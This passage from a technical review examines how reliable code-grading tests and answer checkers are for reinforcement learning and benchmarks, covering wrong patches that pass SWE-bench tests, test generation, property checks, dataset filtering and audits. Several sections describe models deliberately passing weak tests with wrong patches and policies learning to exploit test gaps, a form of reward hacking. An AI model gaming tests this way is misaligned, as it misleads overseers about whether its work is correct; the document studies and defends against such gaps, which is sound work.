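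Comparing patches with the reference matters most when the attacker hasn't seen it. Sonnet 5.5's passing patches matched the reference 31% of the time without the excerpt and 4% of the time with it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the real fix. Rajan points out that the model may also have memorized some of the fixes.

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. The version without the excerpt is closest to reinforcement learning, because a policy doesn't normally see the reference. But a policy also gets many more attempts, and more attempts expose more tasks. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each run, and on 35 different tasks across all runs. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from only two software projects. Even if the tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36%.

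### Why "different from the reference" doesn't mean "wrong"

A bug report rarely specifies every detail of a program's behavior, so two correct patches may return items in a different order or format an error message differently. The reference patch may also include changes that nobody asked for, or contain a mistake. A patch that behaves differently from the reference is therefore not necessarily wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a patch is correct either, because a dozen inputs can miss the one on which the two patches differ.

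One SWE-bench task changes how Django, a web framework, encodes special characters. The reference patch also updates a second function, which decodes those characters when it turns web addresses into links. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that updated only the first function and still passed every test, and classifies its patch as incorrect. Rajan's attacker left out the same update in three patches, which Rajan read and labelled "borderline".

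Rajan also looked for wrong patches in training data, this time from a coding agent that was trying to fix the bugs. The SWE-smith project had released 5,016 recorded attempts, or *trajectories*, used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers kept an attempt only if the patch passed the task's tests, so the tests determined what the model learned from, although this was ordinary fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning. Rajan set aside patches whose text matched the reference patch and ran 873 of the others alongside the reference.

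| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different on at least one tested input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different on an input the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by a model reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 91 of the 169 differences harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference patch did. The 6.9% figure is uncertain because no person labelled these patches, and the models that wrote the inputs and did all the reviewing came from one family, so they could miss the same errors.

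The same method found fewer wrong patches in two other sets of rewarded attempts (5.4% of 485 in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces). Two of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated changes, so the agent could ignore the bug report and still earn full reward.

Different definitions of "wrong" may also explain why two audits of the benchmark DeepSWE conflict. Yao and colleagues found that 43.5% of accepted attempts were wrong. Rajan checked 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 errors, or 0.9%. Before any review, however, 542 of Rajan's patches (40.3%) had differed from the reference on a stated requirement, a share close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Two model screens and a strict final review then excluded nearly all of these from the error count. The audits covered different attempts, so the match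 could be a coincidence, and Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound. Having people label a sample of the 542 patches would help show which audit is more accurate.

### Which wrong programs resemble a policy's?

If a policy hasn't yet trained against the tests, its own failed attempts are the best wrong programs for checking them. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang et al., 2026) comes close to this by refining tests against candidate solutions to the training problems. Past human submissions contain real mistakes, but models may make different ones. Mechanical mutants are probably the least similar to the policy's failures, because each is a correct program with one small change, while a policy that misunderstands a problem may get much more wrong.

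Deliberate attacks on test suites reveal many gaps that ordinary attempts at the tasks don't. Li and colleagues altered the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, using both mechanical operators and a language model, and found that at least one altered patch passed the tests in 77% of tasks. Yet when they added tests to 211 tasks, the success rates of ten leading agents fell by only 4.2% to 9.0%. More tests might have lowered the rates further, but most of the agents' previously accepted patches also passed the added tests.

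Rajan looked for a link between attacks and ordinary scores across 134 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard. Sonnet 5.5 had exploited 28 tasks in its first run, and the submissions' solve rate on these tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on others of similar difficulty. This gap alone doesn't show that weak tests inflate scores, because an attacker can only exploit a task whose tests it can pass. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all 32 tasks that the attacker passed by any means, including real fixes. After accounting for whether the attacker passed a task and combining the three runs, Rajan still found an effect (p = 0.014), but calls it modest.

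Reinforcement learning could make attacks more relevant because it can teach a policy to exploit a weakness. This happened in the digit task of Moya and colleagues, but apparently not in Zhang's runs. The policy's own samples show what the tests are rewarding now, and an attack can add where training could lead if the policy finds the same weakness.

Mechanical changes can still expose faults that attackers miss. Rajan distorted the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran the 780 results through the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted an output that was clearly wrong. Single-attempt attacks had broken none of these five graders. An agent with up to an hour per task had finished four of the five tasks and also broken none. Mechanical tools also make changes that an attacker looking for an easy way to pass has no reason to try.

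### Repairing the tests

Developers can fix a false positive by adding a test that rejects the wrong patch, but a faulty test can also create false negatives by rejecting correct patches. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks, eight of which had existing tests that accepted a patch with different behavior. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six failing tests from a similar run and found a concrete mistake in each, such as a wrong import or a check that contradicted the function's documentation.

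Other tests passed on both the reference and the wrong patch, so they did not reject the wrong patch. Rajan used a language model to judge whether each new test would reject the wrong patch it targeted. Even among tests that passed on the reference, the judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that Rajan could check by running the test. In a run without the reference check, the judge classified seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

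Adding the reference check raised the number of confirmed repairs to only two, but that result is unreliable. A software error had given the test writer the wrong targets, so 19 of the 20 patches it tried to block weren't the ones Rajan had confirmed. The error produced no warning, and Rajan discovered it only by running the tests on the confirmed patches.

A repair therefore has to be checked by running the test, which must pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one. Using both checks, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

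Each of these tests is certain to reject only one known wrong patch, and a test writer who sees that patch may write a test too specific to it. To try to prevent this, the pipeline in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) hides the mutant's code and tells the test writer only which requirement the mutant breaks, what triggers the fault and what goes wrong. The pipeline's first test suites had missed 271 of 1,307 mutants (20.7%), and later versions had to catch those 271.

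Test suites can still have many gaps after extensive repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours fixing or removing faulty tasks. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to look for wrong patches that passed the tests, and it found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

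## Building stronger tests from reference solutions

Most of the repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan failed on the correct patch. A developer can avoid many such mistakes by asking the model only for inputs and running a trusted solution to get the expected outputs. Programming contests suit this method because their official tests are mostly secret but many accepted submissions are public. Contest sites also judge new programs, so researchers can compare their own tests with official verdicts. But training needs tests that run locally, because submitting every rollout to a site would take far too long (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *HARDTESTGEN*).

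### From a problem statement to a test suite

Suppose a problem gives a list of between 1 and 100,000 integers, each from −10⁹ to 10⁹, and asks for the largest sum of one or more consecutive entries. For [2, −5, 3, 4], the answer is 7.

The first step is to write an *input validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement. Correct programs may do anything with an input that breaks those limits. For example, if the statement rules out empty lists, one correct program might return 0 for an empty list and another might crash, so a test with an empty list would reject at least one of them. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced validators for CodeContests, a widely used training set with tests generated by randomly altering existing inputs. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed the validators.

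Language models usually write the validators, and they make mistakes too. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule, then three validators. It keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement to see whether it wrongly rejects valid inputs, but they have no automatic way to find a constraint that the model overlooked. *AutoCode*'s 40 inputs may not reveal such a constraint either, because the same model wrote both the inputs and the validators.

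The next step is to generate inputs of several kinds, since each kind exposes different faults.

| Inputs | Example | A faulty program they expose |
|---|---|---|
| Every small case | all 120 lists of one to four numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1 | returns 0 if every number is negative |
| Random | 1,000 numbers from the full range | considers only runs of up to ten numbers |
| Extreme values | three numbers equal to 10⁹ | stores sums in 32 bits, which hold at most about 2.1 × 10⁹ |
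| Maximum size | 100,000 numbers | adds up all 5 billion runs separately and exceeds the time limit |

Random inputs are unlikely to reveal the error in the first program. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, a random list of 20 numbers is all negative only about once in a million tries.

Some slow programs fail only on inputs with a particular structure. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node in a tree (a network without loops) to its root. A simple program walks each path edge by edge. With 100,000 nodes, this takes about a million steps in a random tree, where paths are short, but 5 billion if the tree is one long chain. To find such inputs, their method has a model describe plausible but flawed solutions and then write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions fail. For yes-or-no problems, the model writes a separate generator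 for each answer. Otherwise, nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" could pass.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from actual faulty programs. A model writes many attempts at each problem, and the method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. The model then writes inputs intended to make at least one of these programs fail. Finally, the method groups the tests by which programs they catch and picks some from every group, so that a small suite covers many kinds of mistake. Its weakness is that it leaves out wrong programs that pass every existing test, because it can't distinguish them from correct ones, and these are the programs that new tests need to catch.

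Models can't reliably write out a valid list of 100,000 numbers, so most of these methods have them write programs that generate test inputs instead. These generators also need checking. He and colleagues print one for a problem about turning one number into another, no larger than 500 million, by repeatedly multiplying by 2 or 3. The generator stops multiplying only after the result has passed 500 million, so most of the inputs it produces are invalid and the validator has to remove them.

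The developer then runs reference solutions on the remaining inputs. He and colleagues use up to eight human-written programs per problem and accept the outputs if two programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. They had at least one supposedly correct program for each of about 32,500 problems, and the method produced tests for 26,600 of them (81.9%), at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. The main reasons for failure were:

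- All the supposedly correct programs were wrong (6.62% of problems).
- The agreement rule eliminated every output (5.85%).
- The method produced no valid inputs (3.72%).

Many problems also need a *special checker*, because more than one output is correct. If the earlier problem asked for the position of the best run instead of its sum, [1, −1, 1] would have three correct answers, because the first number, the last number and the whole list each sum to 1. A special checker would confirm that the positions exist, add up the numbers between them and compare the total with the reference's best sum. He and colleagues needed special checkers for 25.4% of their problems, and Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have several valid answers.

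In interactive problems, the submitted program sends queries to a judging program, which returns responses. Zhou and colleagues have a model write three judging programs and make slightly altered copies of the reference solution. They then apply mutation testing to the judging programs, keeping the one that accepts the reference and rejects the largest number of altered copies.

The last step is to evaluate the suite on programs that have known verdicts and were not used to build it. This can take a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues tested 1.72 million submissions, which required more than 300 million program runs.

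### When two solutions disagree

The agreement rule is a form of *differential testing*, which runs two or more programs for the same task on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. Rajan's comparison of passing patches with the reference patch is also differential testing. It can find errors even when nobody knows the right output.

The programs should be as different as possible. For the largest-sum problem, a developer could compare a fast program that reads the list once with a slow one that adds up every run. The second program is too slow for large inputs, but it is so simple that it is probably correct on small ones. If the fast program returns 0 for [−1] and the slow one returns −1, the developer has found a bug without working out any answers by hand.

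As with Rajan's patches, a disagreement doesn't prove that either program is wrong. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* when they added tests to CodeContests. If a supposedly correct human solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may be mislabelled or the problem may be unsuitable. The team generated up to 150 inputs per problem and kept those on which human solutions agreed. They accepted losing some good data to get cleaner labels, and removed suspicious tests, solutions and whole problems, which left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

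Agreement between two programs is limited evidence that they are correct, because both can make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues tested this on problems invented by a model, which also wrote a fast solution and a slow one for each. They rejected a problem if the two solutions disagreed on any test that the slow one could finish. This removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%.

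By those figures, the check removed about ten problems with wrong solutions and 17 with correct ones out of every 100. Losing the 17 is acceptable if new problems are easy to produce. The remaining 6% are harder to deal with, because the fast solution was wrong but its outputs matched the other solution's. One model wrote the statement and both solutions, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three. Independent human submissions reduce this risk, though people can also share a misconception.

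### Checking properties instead of expected outputs

If no trusted solution exists, a test can check whether the output of the policy's program has the properties that the task requires. The same method, property-based testing, can also find faults in answer checkers.

A sorted list of numbers must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The table shows four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3].

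| Output | In order | Same numbers |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |
| [ ] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes |
| [1, 3] | yes | no |

A correct sorting program must return a list that is in order and has exactly the same elements as the input. Together, these two properties allow only one output for each input, so a tool can generate thousands of random lists and check every result exactly, without running a reference solution. Both properties are needed because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

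Properties are even more useful when several outputs are valid. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and Ana and Cleo are both 30. Either can come first. A direct comparison with a reference would reject one of the two orders, but the property test accepts both. If the task requires people of the same age to stay in their original order, the developer needs to add a third property, or the test will accept some wrong programs.

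For many tasks, the properties that are easy to check don't fully determine the answer. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A test of this property will never reject a correct program, but it will accept one that returns 0 for every pair of places. A policy trained on that test alone could easily learn to return 0. A stronger test checks that a proposed route exists and has the stated length, but the route may still not be the shortest. A reference solution can supply the shortest length, and the test can then accept any real route of that length.

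Special checkers often test directly whether an output has the required properties. For example, one problem in He and colleagues' dataset gives two limits and asks for two different numbers between them, one of which divides the other. For limits of 3 and 10, the pairs 3 and 6, 4 and 8, and 5 and 10 are all correct. The checker tests for these properties and doesn't use the reference output.

He and colleagues also used their special checkers as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, so some of their policy's rewards were already based on properties. Their results don't show how much this helped, because they didn't train a comparison model without the special checkers.

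### Why extra tests can't add false positives

A program usually has to pass every test to earn a reward. Let *A*(*T*) be the set of programs that pass all the tests in a suite *T*. Adding a test *t* gives

$$A(T \cup \{t\}) = A(T) \cap A(\{t\}) \subseteq A(T)$$

A suite with added tests still rejects every program it rejected before, and it may reject others. On any fixed set of programs, adding tests therefore can't raise the FPR or lower the FNR. If the new tests are valid and their expected outputs are right, the FNR stays the same.

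A faulty test can make a verifier much worse even when it lowers the FPR. The verifier in the first section accepted 320 of 400 correct outputs and 30 of 600 wrong ones. Suppose a new test with a wrong expected output rejects 160 of the accepted correct programs and five of the accepted wrong ones. The FPR falls from 5% to 4.2%, but the FNR rises from 20% to 60%, J falls from 0.75 to 0.36, and the accepted-error share rises from 8.6% to 13.5%.

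This rule applies only if a program must pass every test to earn the reward. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, a wrong program that passes one of two tests gets 0.5, and adding a third test that it passes raises its reward to 0.67.

He et al. measured both error types as they added more kinds of test input. The table gives their results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, averaged over four difficulty levels.

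| Inputs in the suite | Accepted-error share | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs written by a model | 57.6% | 7.7% |
| With generated random inputs | 35.3% | 8.0% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 20.8% | 8.3% |

The extra tests removed most of the false positives and rejected few additional correct programs. Part of the improvement probably comes from catching slow programs. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by language models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. But on the hardest problems, 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong.

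Validators don't remove every invalid test. Zhang and colleagues' validator rejected about 30% of the raw tests, but about 10% of those it accepted turned out to be invalid on manual inspection. If invalid tests were spread at random, only about 1.5% of 40-test suites would have none (0.9⁴⁰). Training on these suites still improved the model, so probably either the invalid tests are concentrated in certain problems or correct programs often match the reference's output even on invalid inputs.

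Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward to reduce the harm from invalid tests. A program gets 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. If an invalid test rejects all eight rollouts in a group, a pass-or-fail reward gives each of them 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. With the new reward, a correct program that passes 39 of 40 tests gets 0.0975, slightly more than the 0.05 for a program that passes 20. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns this small difference into a full-sized advantage.

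### How accurate the finished suites are

Zhou and colleagues compared five test suites on 7,538 contest problems, using 26 human submissions for each problem, half of them correct. HardTests is He and colleagues' dataset, and TACO is an older one with inputs written directly by a language model. J is calculated from the two error rates.

| Suite | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 0.46 |
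| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.60 |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 0.62 |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 0.62 |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 0.82 |

Among the first four suites, those with a lower FPR have a higher FNR. The original CodeContests has the lowest FPR of the four partly because its invalid tests reject so many programs, both correct and incorrect. Wang and colleagues found that it rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones on over 4,000 of 10,166 problems. AutoCode is the only suite in the comparison that clearly improves both rates.

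He et al. also tested human submissions, on 800 Codeforces problems, and their results imply an average FNR of 7% for HardTests, 14% for CodeContests and 19% for TACO. All three are well below the rates in the table, where the order of CodeContests and TACO is also reversed, with CodeContests having a much higher FNR. The two papers used different problems, and differences in how they ran the programs could also matter. For example, a slower computer would make more correct programs exceed the time limit.

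AutoCode did much better on a second set of 720 recent problems, with an FPR of 1.3% and an FNR of 1.2%. But the programs being tested came from language models instead of people, and a newer model, GPT-5, wrote the tests. Removing any one of the three kinds of test input raised the FPR to between 1.4% and 1.7%, which suggests that the three kinds catch many of the same errors. The paper reports no training run, so it doesn't show whether the lower error rates lead to a better policy.

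### Training on the stronger tests

The other four papers trained models and tested them on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The scores below are the share of problems solved in one attempt. Each paper used its own selection of problems, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Model | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 36.95% (TACO) | 39.42% (HardTests) |
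| Wang and colleagues, medium problems | Qwen2.5-32B | 78.6% (CodeContests) | 81.2% (CodeContests+) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 65.41% (CodeContests+) | 67.84% (their own) |
| Chambon and colleagues | CWM 32B | 56.4% (standard training) | 55.3% (extra correctness tests) |

The first result is less impressive next to the untrained model, which scored 38.48%. Training with the HardTests suite raised that score by 0.94 points, or about one problem out of 105, while training with TACO lowered it. The difference is larger when the model gets ten attempts at each problem: it solved 59 of the 105 before training, 60 after training with TACO and 68 after training with HardTests.

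In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the gains were smaller on easy problems (95.8% to 96.5%) and hard ones (32.9% to 34.0%). Both versions trained on the same problems, but the selection favoured the new tests because it included only problems where those tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The gains still seem small considering how many correct programs the old tests reject. One possible reason is that a suite that rejects everything gives every rollout the same reward, so those problems waste computing power without teaching the model anything false.

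Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 3 points over CodeContests+, to 68.39%, from combining better tests with the new reward. With the ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the gain was 2.4 points, as in the table. Applying their selection method to the existing tests alone raised the score to 66.91%. Leaving out the validator kept invalid tests in the set and lowered the score from 67.84% to 66.02%, which removed most of the benefit of the new tests.

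They also trained the same model with their own version of the HardTests method and with test inputs written directly by a model. It scored 65.25% with HardTests and 65.75% with the directly written inputs, so HardTests had no advantage, although He and colleagues had found it much better at rejecting wrong programs. A limit of about 40 tests per problem may have reduced its advantage. The paper gives only one score for each setting, so half-point differences are hard to interpret.

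Chambon and colleagues built their tests mainly to reward fast programs. The original CodeContests tests took an average of 0.088 seconds to run, too short to measure speed reliably. Rewarding speed on those tests raised the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution by at most 5% in relative terms. With larger tests, more reliable timing and a redesigned reward, the share for CWM 32B was 50.4%, compared with 30.7% under standard training.

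Adding only correctness tests to standard training did not improve CWM 32B's score on LiveCodeBench. Most of the small drop came from hard problems, where the score fell from 29.8% to 27.3%. The benchmark may not capture the main benefit, because Chambon and colleagues ran it with its own small tests and no time limit, so learning to avoid slow programs could not raise a model's score. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also found no measurable difference from stronger tests, but its experiment used much smaller models and short programs.

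## Reports on filtering and repairing training problems

A verifier that compares outputs with a single reference answer will make mistakes, however well it is built, on questions that ask for an explanation, refer to a missing diagram or have two defensible answers. Teams that prepare training sets therefore delete or rewrite many problems before training starts. Their reports describe the rules for doing this in detail but give much less evidence of how well the rules work.

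### What teams remove

One of the fullest accounts is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a language model whose parameters anyone can download. The team collected several million tasks that a program or a judge model could check, and kept nearly one million. They started with over a million maths and science questions, and their rules for filtering these cover most of what other teams exclude. The examples in this table are invented.

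| Removed | Example | Why the verdict is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and explanations | "Prove that √2 is irrational." | There is no short answer to compare. |
| Guessable questions | "Is 221 a prime number?" | A guess succeeds about half the time. |
| Several questions in one | "Find the area and the perimeter." | One verdict can't describe a half-right answer. |
| Ambiguous or incomplete questions | "How long is the 60 km journey?", with no speed given | The reference depends on an unstated assumption. |
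| Missing figures, tables or earlier parts | "Find the shaded area." | The policy has to guess what the figure shows. |
| Doubtful references | A key that gives 1/4 for the dice problem | The checker rejects correct answers. |

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) applies similar rules to roughly 20,000 problems from competition books and puzzle websites. It leaves out proofs, problems that need diagrams, and answers with no stable format. *Vero* (2026) filters questions about images. A model checks each question for five faults, such as being ambiguous or asking for more numerical precision than the image supports, and any one fault disqualifies the question. One rejected question referred to a structure in a cemetery scene that contained gravestones, crosses, a tower and a statue.

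Some filtering rules are crude. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes any problem containing words such as "How" or "Explain", because the answer may be hard to verify objectively. Taken literally, the rule would also remove "How many ways can five people sit in a row?", which has an exact answer.

Whether a problem is checkable also depends on the verifier. The Beam team excludes proof problems because grading them would need a more sophisticated judge. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, keeps about 5,000 proof problems and grades the answers with rubrics (lists of marking criteria).

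Guessable questions are a different problem from verifier error, because a verifier that accepts a lucky guess may be working correctly. The Beam team is concerned that rewarding guesses teaches the policy to guess instead of working out the answer. They also remove questions that have only a few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix, and questions whose reference answer is unusually common in the collection, such as 0, 1 or π.

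*Prefix Sliding* tests directly for guessing. It removes a problem if a small model answers it correctly in any of eight attempts without reasoning first. If a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, the test removes the problem 90% of the time, compared with 57% for a one-in-ten chance. The test also removes problems that are easy for the small model, which may be no loss if they are easy for the policy too.

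### Rewriting instead of removing

Some faulty problems can be fixed just by clarifying the question. The Beam team found that judge models are inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the reference is 3.5 m/s. A physics answer can also depend on whether the policy takes gravity as 9.8 or 9.81 m/s². The team therefore rewrote such questions to state the units, the precision and any constants, which reduces false negatives without changing the verifier.

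They also turned forum posts into questions with short answers. For example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk became a request for the formula. The new question is easier to check, but a policy can now answer it from memory. The team's filter for guessable questions removes those that need only a memorized formula, so it might remove this question.

In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a ByteDance reasoning model, the developers converted multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions and changed some maths problems so that the answer is a whole number. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) converted all the answers in a dataset of 17,000 problems to whole numbers, which are easy to read and compare. If the original answer has the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, a language model rewrites the question to ask for *a* + *b* + *c*.

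The conversion makes the comparison more reliable, but it can introduce new errors. In one problem from the paper, the volume of a tetrahedron is written as *k*/*m*, and the answer is *k* + *m*. The volume is 3/4, so the correct answer is 7. A policy that wrongly calculates 5/2 also gets 7, and the verifier accepts it. As printed, the problem also doesn't specify lowest terms, so a policy that leaves the volume as 6/8 gets 14 and loses the reward. Adding "in lowest terms" would fix this second error. Accepting a wrong volume is harder to avoid because many fractions have the same sum, although a wrong calculation will rarely give the right sum.

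### Finding wrong references

Wrong references are common enough to need their own filters. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and annotation errors in 62% of sampled database-query problems.

Agreement among attempts at a problem can reveal such mistakes. Suppose the reference answer to the dice problem is 1/4. If a strong model answers 1/3 in 14 of 16 attempts, the reference answer is probably wrong. The Seed team flag a reference answer if the model's answers contradict it but mostly match each other, or if the model needed very little reasoning to reach a different answer. Human experts then check the flagged problems.

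The Beam team have a model review the reference, have a model derive the answer again with tools, or ask several solvers to derive it independently and keep the question only if they agree. They also remove questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, because a weak model is more likely to make the same mistake as a wrong answer key. If the weak model miscounts the dice throws more often than the strong model does, it will match the key's wrong answer of 1/4 more often and get a higher score.

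For the questions from science forums, the team compare several graded attempts with the question and the reference, and use the pattern to decide what is wrong:

| Pattern in the attempts | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Several agree with each other and contradict the reference | Wrong reference |
| Rejected answers make sense under another reading | Ambiguous question |
| The judge accepts an answer and rejects an equivalent one | Unreliable judge |
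| None of these | Difficult question |

Keeping only questions on which solvers agree favours easy problems. Three independent solvers are all right 73% of the time if each has a 90% chance of being right, but only 12.5% of the time if each has a 50% chance. The Seed team's rule should lose fewer hard problems, because it doesn't treat scattered answers as evidence against the reference answer. But it can miss a wrong reference answer to a very hard problem, since the solvers may never agree on an answer. Neither rule catches a wrong reference answer that most of the solvers also give.

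### Problems that every attempt passes or fails

Many teams also filter by *pass rate*, the share of sampled attempts that the verifier accepts. A problem is too easy to teach the policy anything if every attempt passes, and may be too hard or impossible if every attempt fails. *Prefix Sliding* removes problems that strong models never solve because they may be impossible. The Beam team does the same with tasks in a computer terminal, though they acknowledge that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible.

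If a solver succeeds on a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁶, or 0.44.

| Chance of solving the problem | No success in 16 attempts | No success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (impossible) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 3% | almost 0% |

Suppose a collection contains 100 impossible problems, 300 hard ones that the solver gets right 5% of the time, and 600 that it gets right at least half the time. With 16 attempts per problem, a zero-pass filter removes all 100 impossible problems and about 132 hard ones, so most of the problems it removes are solvable. Hard problems fall from 33% to 22% of the solvable ones. With 64 attempts, the filter would remove only about 11 hard problems, but sampling would take four times as much compute.

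Verifier errors make this bias worse. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers to a hard problem, the observed pass rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of no success in 16 attempts rises to 67%. The filter then removes problems that the verifier handles badly, so the verifier's FNR is lower on the remaining problems even though the verifier itself hasn't changed.

The filter can also miss wrong reference answers. If 20% of attempts at the dice problem make the same mistake as the answer key, there is a 97% chance that the verifier will accept at least one of 16 attempts. The problem then looks moderately difficult, so a filter that removes only the extremes will keep it, and training will reward the mistake.

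A filter applied once before training can permanently remove problems that the policy might later learn to solve. Yu and colleagues filter during training instead. They sample 16 rollouts per problem and skip the group if all or none are correct, so the problem can return later, when the policy may be better at it. Policies can improve a great deal during training. At the start of Beam's training, the model reliably solved only about 10% of its competitive programming problems, and by the end it solved about 70%. Filtering with a stronger model, as the Beam team did for terminal tasks, removes fewer of the problems that the policy could later learn to solve, but it still removes some.

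*MathForm* (2026), which trains a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, takes nearly the opposite approach and draws its training problems from statements that its own pipeline had never translated successfully. From about 20,000 of these, it removes statements that have several reasonable translations or are too hard for the model, which leaves 3,000. Because it checks for ambiguity separately, it doesn't remove a problem just because the pipeline failed to translate it.

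### How well do the filters work?

Pipeline reports rarely show how many sound problems the filters removed or how many faulty ones they left in. They usually give the number of problems before and after filtering, and sometimes only one of these. For example, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* keeps 4,325 of roughly 20,000 problems, but the 78% it removed includes duplicates and problems of unsuitable difficulty, as well as problems that can't be checked. The Seed team likewise reports reducing several hundred thousand problems to 100,000.

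A team could estimate both by relabelling a sample of removed problems and a sample of kept ones. To measure the effect on the policy, it would have to train twice, with and without one filter. *DAPO* reports something close to this comparison for a rule that skips uninformative groups. Adding the rule raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. But it was the last of several changes added in sequence, and it skips these groups whether or not the verifier graded them correctly. The gain therefore doesn't show what removing faulty problems would achieve.

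It is also hard to tell from final scores whether a particular filter helped or hurt the model. The Beam team changed the data, the verifiers and the training method together, and kept removing tasks as they noticed new faults during training.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

The best counts of faulty problems come from benchmarks, where a wrong verdict distorts published scores and so attracts more scrutiny. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) details the audit that Rajan cites, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

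At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description:

- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%).** They require a detail that the description doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** They check work that the description doesn't ask for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
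- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tasks are more likely to end up in such a group. The 82 or so faulty tasks are 16% of the full benchmark of 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362.

Even the minimum is high for a set that people had already filtered. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Human review evidently misses many such faults, perhaps because a reviewer who reads the reference patch can easily overlook what the description leaves out.

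The audit also revealed a weakness in pass-rate filters. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter, recalled from the software's release notes. A zero-pass filter that used GPT-5.2 would have kept the task, although a policy that hadn't learned about the parameter would have little chance of passing.

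OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Model agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

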